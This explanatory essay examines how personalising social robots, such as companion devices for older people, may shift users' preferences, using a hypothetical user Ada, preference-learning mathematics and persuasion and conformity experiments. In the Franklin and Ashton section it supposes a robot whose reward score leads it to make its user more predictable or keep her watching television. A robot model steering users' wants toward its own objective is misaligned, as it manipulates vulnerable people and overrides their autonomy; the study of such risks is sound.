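# How social robots that adapt to their users can change what those users want, and when this becomes manipulation

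## What is an adaptive social robot, and why might it change what its user wants?

A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through speech, gaze, gesture or other social signals. Such robots tutor children, lead patients through exercises and keep older people company. Many newer robots keep a record of their user and change their behaviour to suit them. Their makers present this as a service, since a robot that has learned what its user likes can offer more of it.

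In *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022), Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argued that fitting a robot to its user's likes changes what the user does, and that what people do shapes what they like. They concluded that such robots risk being manipulative. If they are right about how likes change, a maker cannot defend a robot's behaviour just by saying that the user wants it, because the robot may have helped create that want.

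Ada, a hypothetical retired woman, has a companion robot at home. Each evening it suggests either a walk with a neighbour or television with the robot, and she can accept or decline. At first she prefers the walk. Could months of suggestions, adjusted to her responses, lead her to prefer television? If so, would anyone have wronged her?

### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

Roboticists use several terms for fitting a robot to a person, sometimes interchangeably. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of them by who starts the change, how it happens and how far it reaches.

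With customisation, users change the robot's settings themselves. Ada opens a menu and picks a deeper voice, or limits the robot to one reminder a day. She knows what she changed, and the setting stays the same until she changes it again. This takes effort, and people who lack the time, skill or confidence to work through a menu may end up with a robot that suits them badly.

Adaptation starts with the robot responding to its surroundings. For example, it turns to face whoever is speaking, or adjusts its volume to the noise in the room. It needs no record of Ada to do this, and it would treat anyone else in her chair the same way. The rules it follows often assume an average user, who may be unlike Ada.

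The robot also initiates personalisation, but here it draws conclusions about one particular person and stores them in a user model. This model is an estimate of the person's preferences, habits, abilities or needs, which the robot revises as new evidence comes in. Ada's robot might infer that she accepts a walk on most dry evenings but turns it down after a bad night. Andriella and colleagues describe a robot tutor that matches its feedback to a child's pace of learning and an assistive robot that times its reminders to an older adult's routine. They connect personalisation with worries about transparency and autonomy because most of it happens without the user's direct input.

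Andriella and colleagues place the three on a continuum, and a single robot may do all of them in one conversation. The time a robot spends with a user probably matters more than the labels, because a user model gains depth only through repeated encounters. A robot that greets visitors at a conference does little more than adapt, while a home companion can go on personalising for years. Because talk at home may touch on anything, the companion's model is also broader but less dependable than that of a robot that only teaches reading. Franklin and Ashton use "adaptive" for robots that learn a user's preferences and tailor their behaviour to them, so in the newer vocabulary their argument is about personalisation.

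Recommendation feeds and chatbots also personalise, but a social robot is embodied, meaning it has a physical body in the same space as the user. Andriella and colleagues report that people readily credit an embodied robot with intentions, emotions and competence. They suggest that a user may therefore read a personalised gesture as a sign of care and find it harder to overlook than the same adjustment on a screen.

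### Robots on sale in 2026

ElliQ, which the Israel-based company Intuition Robotics has sold since 2022, comes closest to Ada's robot. It looks like a small desk lamp next to a touch screen, and it can light up and speak when its user enters the room. In *Building a companion* (2026), Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues call it "semi-embodied", meaning that it shares the user's space, senses the user's presence and starts conversations through speech, light and movement. Two of the paper's seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, so it is well informed about the design but not independent. A subscription starts at $40 a month after a $250 fee (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Forget Gen Z*, 2026), though some older people get the device free through public bodies such as New York's Office for the Aging. Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for it in 2026.

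Unlike a smart speaker, which waits for a command, the social robot ElliQ speaks first, proposing stretching exercises, a trivia game or a call to a relative. Intuition Robotics' *Proactivity 101* (2019) explains how it chooses. The robot learns the user's interests and daily routine, partly by asking. It also learns how the user likes to be approached, including how often, at what hour, and whether a blunt request works better than a friendly one. The stated aim of learning how to approach the user is to find "the most effective way to help you reach your goal". The robot's model of the user therefore includes an estimate of what gets this particular person to say yes, and that estimate would work just as well for a goal the user had not chosen.

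Intuition Robotics is open about trying to change its users' behaviour. Its code of ethics, in *Building responsible AI*, refers to its AI's power to "drive human behavior change" and notes that users often trust and follow its unprompted recommendations. The code therefore says that the user's wishes should govern these recommendations when possible, and that the robot should encourage contact with other people and limit how often it starts an interaction each day. It is unclear how strict this limit is. The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, told Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, that while good health care providers take pride in contacting a patient once a month, "We do it 45 times a day." Skuler also said that a goal proposed by a doctor or a relative takes effect only once the user agrees to it. But according to Berlinger and colleagues, when users connect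 the robot to their health care professionals, those professionals set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions.

In a press interview, Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that after about four years ElliQ was like having somebody living with him, and that he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. Dena Divelbiss, a retired administrative assistant in Maryland, exercises more often and has met new people since she installed an ElliQ in February 2025, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. One person's story cannot show that the robot caused the change, but it is a reminder that a robot's suggestions can encourage people to see a neighbour as well as to watch television.

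Moflin, a furry robot pet about 18 centimetres long from the Japanese electronics company Casio, learns from its owner but suggests nothing. It does not understand speech. Casio says it converts features of a voice into stored data, uses them to recognise a frequent speaker as its owner, and develops a "personality" over about 50 days of handling. Stroking and hugging make its simulated emotions more positive, and neglect makes them more negative. Casio has supplied Moflin to a Tokyo hospital since February 2026 as company for child patients, according to *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) in The Straits Times. Moflin's user model must contain very little information, but a toy that grows livelier with petting and droops without it still encourages its owner to pay attention to it.

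The U1, a life-size humanoid with silicone skin, is at the other extreme. The Chinese firm UBTech launched it in mid-2026 for companionship at home, as Chang reported in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (2026). A UBTech executive, quoted in KrASIA's *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*, said its language model was over 90% accurate across more than 20 emotional states. The robot is designed to follow changes in a user's emotions over a long relationship. For some customised units, UBTech plans to reproduce the face and voice of a designated person. Franklin and Ashton had already pointed out that physical presence lets a robot gather rich data from which to infer intention and emotion. If the U1 performs as UBTech describes, its user model will be able to draw on much more than a record of accepted and declined walks.

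### What a preference is

In economics, a person who chooses one option over another is usually said to prefer it. Psychologists also count judgements of liking and disliking as preferences, and some distinguish a desire, which has a single object, from a preference, which compares alternatives. To cover all these uses, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference as any mental process that brings about a sense of liking or disliking, whether conscious and reflective or unconscious and automatic. For Ada's case, it is most useful to treat a preference as a liking for one thing over another. That liking may be reflective (she has thought about it and values her neighbour's company) or automatic (at seven o'clock she reaches for the remote control without thinking).

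Under this wide definition, a habit or an emotional reaction can count as a preference, or as part of one. Someone who reserves the word for considered judgements will find fewer cases of preference change than Franklin and his co-authors do, so part of any disagreement about how often robots change preferences will be about what "preference" means.

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so a robot has to rely on two main kinds of evidence. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. The term goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. If Ada accepts the walk on most evenings when the robot offers it, the robot infers that she prefers walking. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. People's choices do not always show what they like, because people sometimes act in haste or without knowing their options. Their answers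 may also be untruthful, and the wording of a question can sway them.

When what a user says she wants conflicts with what she chooses, somebody has to decide which to trust. Suppose Ada tells the robot that she would rather walk, but then accepts the television four nights out of five. She may really prefer television, or she may choose it only because the sofa is nearer. Franklin and colleagues note that commercial recommender systems have mostly replaced ratings with behavioural data, because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do. A robot built on the same principle would treat Ada as someone who prefers television.

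### The argument of Franklin and Ashton

Their reasoning has four premises:

1. A social robot learns what its user prefers, by observing the user or by asking, and adapts its behaviour to fit.
2. The adapted behaviour changes what the user does.
3. Changed behaviour changes preferences. Preferences guide action, but people also come to like things because they have been doing them.
4. A robot with an objective of its own can exploit this, shifting preferences to suit the objective, for instance by making people more predictable.

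The first three premises describe a side effect that nobody has to intend. Franklin and Ashton call it an "externality", a term from economics. Suppose Ada has a cold and chooses television three nights running. The robot revises its estimate and offers television more often. Ada tends to accept whatever is offered, so she watches more, gets to know the characters in a serial and falls out of the habit of going for walks. By spring she would choose television even if the robot offered both, although at every step it was choosing its offers to match what she seemed to want.

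The fourth premise gives the robot a motive, or something that works like one. Engineers commonly train a learning system with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system develops whatever behaviour makes the total score high. Suppose Ada's robot scores a point whenever it correctly anticipates what she will accept. It can earn more points by getting to know her better, or if she becomes more predictable, for example by watching the same programme every night. The score does not distinguish between these two routes. A cruder objective could also act as a motive. If the score counted hours spent with the robot, television would earn more points than the walk from the first evening. Whether taking either route would amount to manipulation depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

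The paper is a three-page position paper with no experiment. Each premise relies on other people's studies, which don't always match it closely. For example, the paper claims that behaviour tailored to a user's preference changes the user's behaviour, but the source it cites is a survey of robots' nonverbal communication, which is a different subject.

The wording of the third premise also grows stronger as the paper goes on. Early on, behaviour "can" lead to the formation of new preferences. A page later, the adapted robot "can and will" change them. By the conclusion, "any change in behaviour" that a robot brings about results in new preferences. This last version is surely false. A man can step aside to let a robot pass without coming to prefer stepping aside, and Ada may take a pill because the robot reminded her without feeling any differently about pills.

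The argument needs only some of the behaviour changes that robots cause, probably those that a person repeats over weeks, to shift some preferences that matter to the person's life. It does not need the strong version, in which every change of behaviour alters preferences. But under the weaker claim, showing that robots change behaviour is not enough to show that they change preferences. Robots might be good at changing one sort of behaviour, such as following an instruction on the spot, while preferences grow out of another sort, such as habits that people take up freely. Premises two and three could then both be true without any change in Ada's taste for walking. Only a study that follows people from the robot's behaviour to their preferences could rule that out.

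Such a study would also need a comparison without the robot, because Ada might have switched to television anyway if her knee got worse or the neighbour moved away. An induced preference change is a change in what a person wants that would not have happened without the system. Ada's new taste can therefore be attributed to the robot only if she would have kept her old one without it.

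## How does a robot learn what a user prefers, and how can it misread the user?

To tell whether Ada's robot has changed her preferences, we need to know what they were before, and the robot's own user model is probably the fullest record of them. But the model can become badly inaccurate while her preferences stay the same, and anyone who trusted it would then report a change that never happened.

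Roboticists usually represent a person's preferences as a reward function, which gives higher scores to what she likes more. The robot has to infer these scores from what she does.

### Choices, answers and demonstrations

Ada's acceptances and refusals are the easiest evidence to collect, because she produces them anyway. But the robot has to use them without knowing why she made them.

A robot can also learn what a user prefers by asking her. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot arm that is learning to put away dishes. It carries a plate close to the table, then carries one high above it, and the user picks the motion she likes better. Her answer is easy to give but contains little information, so designers have the robot choose the questions it will learn most from. In simulations and user studies, Habibian and colleagues found that such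 questions revealed no more to the user about the robot's progress than random ones did. A user who cannot tell what the robot has inferred about her cannot easily correct it.

In a demonstration, the user performs the task herself, for instance by steering the robot's arm by remote control. Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration gives much more information than a comparison because it covers every step of the task. But it is often a poor guide to what the person wants, because arms with many joints are hard to steer and people may not want a robot to act as they do. Bıyık cites research suggesting that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Bıyık's method therefore starts with demonstrations to get a rough estimate of the user's preferences, then refines it with comparison questions.

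*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula can cover all these kinds of evidence and several more, such as pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. In each case the person picks from a set of options, even if nobody has listed them. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that she preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. Likewise, Anthony Niemiec reveals a preference whenever he tells his ElliQ to leave him alone for a while.

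Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot may be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. If Ada's robot offers only television on Monday and she says yes, she has shown that she likes television better than nothing. The robot misreads her if it records that she chose television over a walk.

### Three evenings of television

The standard model of choice assumes that people usually pick what they like better, but not always. If option A is worth uA to a person and option B is worth uB, the probability that she chooses A is

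P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

The number b, often called the rationality coefficient, measures how closely the user's choices follow her preferences. When b is 0, she chooses at random, and when it is very large, she almost always takes the option she prefers. Because b multiplies the difference in value between the options, the robot can't tell from her choices alone whether she has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a mild preference and chooses carefully.

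The robot combines this model with Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis about the person, multiplies each one by the probability of her actual choice under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose b is 1 and Ada's robot considers two hypotheses, which it initially treats as equally likely: she prefers television by 1 unit, or she prefers the walk by 1 unit. The formula gives a 73% chance that she will choose television on a given evening if she prefers it, and a 27% chance if she prefers the walk. Each evening of television multiplies the odds in favour of the television hypothesis by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. One such evening raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a second to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. If Ada stayed in on those three evenings because she had a cold, the robot now assigns a 95% probability to her preferring television, even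 though the cold explains her choices just as well.

Real systems work in much the same way, but with many more hypotheses. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people teach a small social robot called Blossom to make gestures that express its state. The user ranks several behaviours, and the method treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the user picks a favourite, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. A Bayesian update then revises the robot's estimate of how much the user cares about each feature of a behaviour.

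### When the robot makes one option easier

Now suppose that Ada still prefers the walk by 1 unit, but the robot has begun to make television easier. At seven o'clock it has the screen on and the serial ready, while for the walk she has to find her shoes and ring the neighbour. Suppose also that this convenience is worth 1.5 units to her and that the robot's model leaves it out.

When she decides, television now comes out ahead by half a unit, so by the formula she will choose it 62% of the time. Each evening of television adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds for the television hypothesis, and each walk subtracts 1, so the log-odds rise by about 0.245 an evening on average. After 20 evenings the expected log-odds are about 4.9, which makes the robot about 99% sure that Ada prefers television. In roughly one in five runs of 20 evenings, she would happen to take enough walks to leave the robot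 undecided or leaning toward the right answer. But more evenings make the error more likely and the robot more confident.

In this example, the robot has misread Ada's preference, which has not changed. The cause is the 1.5 units missing from its model, not a shortage of data. If the model had included them, the same 20 evenings would have left the robot more than 99% sure, on average, that she prefers the walk.

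The robot cannot discover the missing units of convenience from Ada's choices as long as the convenience stays the same every evening. If she prefers the walk by 1 unit but finds television 1.5 units easier, she chooses television 62% of the time. She would choose it just as often if she had once preferred the walk but now preferred television by half a unit and found the two equally easy. The pattern of choices is the same in both cases, so the robot cannot tell from her choices alone whether it has misread her or her preference has really changed.

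The error also reinforces itself. Suppose Ada watches television for three evenings because she has a cold, and the robot concludes that she likes television and starts getting the screen ready. If it had kept offering the walk and television on equal terms, she would have chosen the walk on 73% of evenings once she recovered, and the robot's mistake would have disappeared in about a week. Instead, the prepared screen leads her to watch television more often, and the robot counts those evenings as further evidence that she likes it. The user model is learning from data that it helped to generate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the same loop in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative advertisements and then naively concludes from their purchases that they really like the product.

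A robot can fall into this loop even if it gains nothing by changing its user.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The calculations so far counted every evening equally, which makes sense only if Ada's preferences stay the same. Engineers call this assumption stationarity, and most preference-learning methods rely on it. Dennler and colleagues, for example, estimate one fixed set of weights for each user.

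Assuming stationarity leads to the opposite error when a preference does change. Suppose Ada has preferred the walk by 1 unit for 100 evenings and then comes to prefer television by 1 unit. The robot has so much evidence for the walk that it will need, on average, about 100 more evenings just to become undecided.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies another way the assumption can fail, when the person is still learning what she likes. In the paper's example, she is trying out different ways of arranging a desk. A robot that assumes she likes whatever she does most often will mistake her experiments for her preferences.

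A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem named after slot machines. A player faces several levers with unknown average payouts and has to divide her pulls between trying levers out and using the one that has paid best so far. In the assistive version, the human names a lever, but the robot decides which one to pull. Only the human sees the payout, so the robot has to infer the payouts from the levers she names.

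If the human already knows the payouts and only occasionally names the wrong lever, helping her is easy. The robot pulls the lever she has named most often, and Chan and colleagues proved that its expected losses stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail badly with a human who is still learning and always names the lever that has paid best so far. If an early pull of the better lever happens to pay badly, she may stop naming it, and the robot, which copies her, then never tries it again.

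A robot that allows for the user's learning can avoid this. The strategies that Chan and colleagues computed had roughly three stages. The robot tries out options on the human's behalf, lets her choose while it watches, and then acts on what it has seen. They were surprised to find that people who learn well on their own are not always the easiest to help. Someone who stays with a lever after a win and switches after a loss does rather badly alone. But the robot can infer from each of her moves whether the last pull paid, so it can do as well as if it had seen the payouts.

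*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) extended the work to tasks with several steps. A simulated person moved around a small grid, and a program watching had to infer which of 25 possible reward functions the person had. A random guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the program wrongly assumed that a learner's behaviour did not change over time, it did barely better than that, even after 181 demonstrations. When it allowed for learning, it did much better, usually even if its model of how the person learned was somewhat wrong.

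Giles and Chan also found that a user who is still learning can sometimes reveal more about her preferences than an expert. For example, two buttons might each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An expert who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so her presses reveal nothing about her taste in fruit. But a beginner who gets an apple from the left button and presses it again shows that she likes apples.

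Both studies used mathematics and simulated people, so they show what can go wrong in principle, but not how often it does. They also assume that the payouts exist from the start and the person only discovers them. A robot that tries something new for her can therefore reveal a taste she already has, but cannot give her a new one. Neither model covers the case where Ada comes to enjoy the serial more because she keeps watching it.

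### Why more data may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general limit. They model a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions with whatever biases and lapses she has. The robot sees only the behaviour. They assume that it knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so it could learn nothing from further observation.

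Many combinations of a user's wants and planner, the process that turns wants into choices, fit the same behaviour equally well. If Ada always chooses television, she may like it and be good at getting what she likes. She may also dislike it but always pick what she likes least, or she may not care and choose it out of habit. Any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, given a suitable planner.

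The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does not help the robot. Reversing two signs turns "likes television and chooses well" into "dislikes television and chooses badly", so the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most of us would accept, in which Ada has certain preferences and certain human biases, is more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to specify those biases. They support this last claim with informal arguments and state it as a conjecture.

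In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet. She would make this move if she wanted his money and judged from the cards that she would win. She would also make it if she wanted to flatter him by losing and judged from his confident manner that he had the better hand.

People still judge one another's wishes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observing behaviour. A robot's designer has to supply some too. In Ada's case, these included b = 1 and the idea that neither option was easier than the other. Trusting what she says about herself is another, since speech is also behaviour. A robot can therefore still learn preferences, but its conclusions about its user rest partly on its designer's view of how people go wrong.

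*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a system can detect that its user is biased. It first considers a user who misjudges outcomes at a fixed rate. Suppose that Ada enjoys 80% of her walks and 60% of her television evenings but registers only half of the enjoyable ones. Under the paper's model of how she learns, she will behave exactly like an unbiased person who enjoys 40% of walks and 30% of television evenings. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method based on her actions alone can tell these two people apart better than guessing. A robot can still learn which option she likes better, because the walk comes first in both cases. The order reverses only if she registers bad experiences as good more often than she registers good ones as good.

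Confirmation bias does more damage. A user with this bias discounts disappointments, and the surer she already is, the more she discounts them. Biechy and colleagues showed that such a user has some chance of staying with the worse option forever. They also found that arranging a run of bad outcomes can reveal the bias, because an unbiased user soon gives up while a biased one carries on. To test Ada this way, the robot would have to deliberately spoil her television viewing for several nights, and the test may still fail if her bias is of the fixed kind.

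A gentler intervention would be for the robot to stop preparing the screen and make the two options equally easy for a few weeks. If Ada went back to walking on about 73% of evenings, the convenience had caused her to choose television more often. If she still chose television 62% of the time, her preferences had probably changed.

### Robots that keep notes

Several systems from 2026 use a language model and store what they learn about the user in words. PHILIA, the robot system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), saves lasting facts about its user in text files. If the user once mentioned a preference for sugar-free drinks, the robot can retrieve that note when the user later asks for afternoon tea. In experiments in *M2HRI* (2026), robots without such a memory could hold a coherent conversation, but it was impersonal. Ada could easily read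 and correct a note such as "prefers television in the evening", but unlike a Bayesian estimate, the note may not include how sure the robot is.

Notes on a user's preferences also go out of date. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested this with a language-model agent that fetched and placed objects in simulated homes and offices. Other language models played 40 users with unusual tastes. After the agent had learned these tastes, the researchers altered each user's profile, so that someone who had liked Coke might now like Sprite. They compared the share of tasks that each of four versions of the agent got right.

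| Version of the agent | Before the change | After the change and a period of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory, asks questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory, accepts corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that only asked questions did worse than the one with no memory at all. Once it had recorded a preference with confidence, it did not ask again and kept serving Coke. In a second test, on online shopping, this version still beat the one without memory, so outdated notes do not always do such harm. Liang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, an agent's mistakes grow in proportion to time if it receives no corrections, while an agent that updates after its first error makes about one mistake for each change of taste.

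Some recent methods do track changing preferences, but in this experiment the researchers, not the agent, caused the change. An agent of this kind records that the user now likes Sprite but not what caused the change, so it would record a taste it had produced itself in the same way. It also depends on users to object. Ada tends to accept whatever the robot offers, so she would seldom trigger a correction.

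*Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026) proposes that a social robot should estimate long-term and short-term preferences separately, as recommender systems already do. This would help with Ada's cold, which should affect only the short-term estimate. It is hard to choose how quickly a system should adapt, because one that adapts too slowly misses real changes, while one that adapts too quickly mistakes a bad week for a new taste. *AdaHome* (2026), a paper on smart-home assistants, describes continual adaptation to users' preferences as still underexplored. Andriella and colleagues note that the feedback people give a robot can be contradictory as well as changeable.

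*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) draws on a million records of what real users engaged with, and follows 1,554 sustained interests. For 77% of these interests, the person kept returning to the same category, and 13% faded. The paper treats repeated engagement as usually safe to store as a long-term preference. Ada's television evenings would qualify under this rule, although she chose many of them only because the screen was already on.

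## How far do robots change what people do?

The value of 1.5 units for Ada's prepared screen in the arithmetic above is invented. Experiments give a better idea of how far a real robot can shift what people do, although most measure a choice made soon after someone first meets the robot. Such short-term results are not enough for Franklin and Ashton's argument. Their second premise concerns a robot that has adapted its behaviour to one person, and it supports the rest of the argument only if the effect lasts long enough to form a habit.

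Roboticists have often thought that having a body makes a machine more engaging, and therefore perhaps more persuasive. Ada's robot has both a body and a detailed user model, so if it influenced her strongly, either could be responsible.

### Requests and advice from a single robot

In one of the first experiments, a humanoid robot at the Museum of Science in Boston asked visitors for donations. Siegel's thesis on the project, *Persuasive robotics* (2009), reports tests of the effects of touch, the distance between robot and visitor, the robot's apparent gender and how autonomous it seemed. A conference paper, *Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009), concentrates on gender. According to the MIT Media Lab's project summary, also titled *Persuasive Robotics*, men were more likely to give money to a female robot, while women showed little preference. People were also more likely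 to donate if others had seen them shake the robot's hand.

These results come from comparing one version of a robot with another, so they show that details of presentation matter, but not that a robot collects more than a poster or a human volunteer would. The effect of being watched presumably comes more from the other visitors than from the robot. The effect of gender may also depend on the customer. Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* describes a later study in which a service robot's apparent gender mainly affected customers who felt they had little power.

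Putting a robot in charge does not seem to make people more willing to follow it. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto tested 32 people aged 18 to 41 with Pepper, a humanoid robot presented either as the authority or as an assistant to a human authority. People were more likely to trust its help when it was the assistant, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* A companion robot is normally an assistant. Ada's robot suggests and never orders, so she is more likely to go along with it if this result holds outside the laboratory.

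*Effective persuasion strategies for socially assistive robots* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) tested a robot that used one of two techniques borrowed from human persuaders, displaying goodwill towards the participant or similarity to them. These displays significantly increased the robot's influence on what people did. But people did not rate the robot any differently, and their opinion of it did not predict their behaviour. Winkle and colleagues suspect that questionnaires are a poor way to measure how people see a robot. The participants may also not have noticed what had influenced them. If either explanation is right, asking Ada whether her robot influences her would be a bad way to find out.

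A robot that keeps a user model can also easily make itself seem similar to its user. Once it has recorded that Ada grew up by the sea, it can tell her that it likes the sea.

### Conforming to a group of robots

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who answered alone were almost always right. When a group of actors first gave the same wrong answer, participants repeated it in roughly a third of the rounds. Several teams have since replaced the actors with robots.

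The first experiments on whether people conform to robots found no significant conformity, according to *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018). One team used four humanoid robots, and another had its robots look at each other in synchrony. Salomons and colleagues thought people didn't conform because the task, comparing the lengths of lines, had an obvious answer, so they switched to a game that didn't.

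Thirty people each played 20 rounds with three snowman-shaped robots, each 15 centimetres tall. In each round the player heard a word and chose which of six whimsical drawings fitted it best. Half of the players then saw how many votes each drawing had received before giving a final answer. The other half could also change their answers but saw no votes.

In six of the rounds, all three robots voted for the same drawing, and it was never the player's. Players who saw these votes switched to the robots' choice 29% of the time, compared with 6% for players who did not see them. The robots said nothing during these rounds, so the votes alone must have caused the difference. At first, players conformed about as often as Asch's participants had, but many stopped once the robots had chosen a wrong answer.

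A player who is unsure and sees three votes for another drawing has a good reason to reconsider, whoever cast them. Psychologists call changing an answer for this reason informational conformity. In normative conformity, people give in to group pressure although they still think the group is wrong. Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues ran a follow-up with 63 participants and concluded in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* that robots can cause both.

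In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) used Asch's line-judging task, where people have little need for anyone else's opinion and a shift is probably due to pressure. Sixty adults answered alone, after three human actors, or after three small humanoid robots. In the 12 rounds where the group was wrong, human actors lowered the log-odds of a right answer by 1.64, a clear effect. Robots raised the log-odds by 0.26, which is well within the range of chance. But with only 20 people in each condition, the experiment had a 78% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect and could easily have missed a small one.

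Children did go along with the robots' wrong answers. Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 pupils aged seven to nine, about half of them alone and half with the robots. Those tested alone were right 87% of the time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*. With the robots, accuracy fell significantly when the robots were wrong (a coefficient of −0.37 in log-odds) but not when they were right, so the children were not simply distracted.

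In those rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. This figure is a share of wrong answers, not the share of children who conformed. Each round offered two wrong lines, so about half of the wrong answers would have matched through guessing alone.

The experiment did not test children answering after other children, so it cannot show whether robots pressure a child more or less than classmates do. Vollmer and colleagues also accept that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. They point out that a robot always has an owner and may carry some of that owner's authority.

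Adults will follow a machine if they think it knows better. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an experiment in which people conformed more to an AI than to a human when counting things, but more to a human when interpreting an image. This seems to conflict with the result of the drawing game, which was also about meaning. However, players in the drawing game learned the correct answer after every round, so they could judge how well the robots guessed. Both results make sense if adults go along with a machine when they are unsure and have some reason to think it competent.

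If so, Ada's robot will influence her more on some matters than on others. She knows better than the robot whether she enjoys her neighbour's company, but she may well believe the robot when it says that the pavement is icy, or that she slept badly and ought to rest.

### Does the body matter?

None of these experiments compared a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, statistically pools the results of earlier experiments that did. It covers how human-like people found the robot, how strongly they felt they were with a real social being (social presence), and how engaged they were.

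| Outcome | Studies pooled | Participants | Average effect (correlation) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 11 | 642 | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

A correlation of zero would mean that the robot's physical presence made no difference. All three intervals include zero, so none of the outcomes differed significantly between physical and virtual robots. Splitting the virtual robots into those on screens and those in virtual reality did not reveal a difference in human-likeness or social presence either.

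This casts doubt on the assumption that a physical robot must feel more real to people, but it does not prove that bodies make no difference. The intervals for social presence and engagement extend to −0.41, which would be a considerable effect. The results also varied between studies by much more than chance would explain, so a body may matter in some situations and not in others. The participants were about 30 years old on average, whereas many buyers of companion robots are in their seventies or eighties.

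More importantly for Ada, Esterwood and colleagues did not analyse persuasion or compliance. They discuss an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, which found that physical robots did better on objective measures, such as people's behaviour, but no better on people's own ratings. That would match the experiment by Winkle and colleagues, where the robot's influence showed in what people did but not in their questionnaire answers. But five of the engagement studies in Esterwood and colleagues' analysis used objective measures, and they showed no significant difference. It remains unclear whether a body gives a robot special influence over behaviour.

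Some of the influence people attribute to a robot's body may come from its voice. Schreuter and colleagues had a virtual assistant with no body advise people during a general-knowledge quiz. People changed their answers to match its advice significantly more often when it spoke in a human voice than when it used text.

Even a robot with no advantage over a screen could influence people a good deal. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt either with a person or with a chatbot, virtual character or robot that performed equally well. People relied on the machine about as much as on the person, and adapted their own behaviour to it about as much. But they were clearly less generous towards machines, for example when dividing money. A companion robot could still influence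 Ada without her generosity, as long as she relies on what it tells her.

### Robots that run on language models

The robots in the older experiments followed fixed scripts or simple rules. A robot that runs on a language model can compose its arguments during the conversation and answer objections. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, connected GPT-4 Turbo to a Pepper robot and had it advise 12 people. The participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each division, the robot argued for whichever option the person had given least, and the person could question it before dividing again.

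People did as the robot suggested in 22 of 36 attempts, or 61%. They complied most often about food (9 of 12) and least often about charities (6 of 12). The robot typically asked for little, such as moving ten francs, and it complimented people whether or not they agreed. The researchers found no sign that it had changed anyone's wider attitudes to the topics. One woman said the robot was not persuasive at all, although she had followed all three of its suggestions.

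This pilot study had too few people for statistical tests and no comparison group who reconsidered their choices without hearing from the robot. In the drawing game, only 6% of answers moved to the robots' choice when players could not see the votes, but people may be more willing to adjust a budget than to abandon a drawing. The 61% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of the robot's arguments in this sample.

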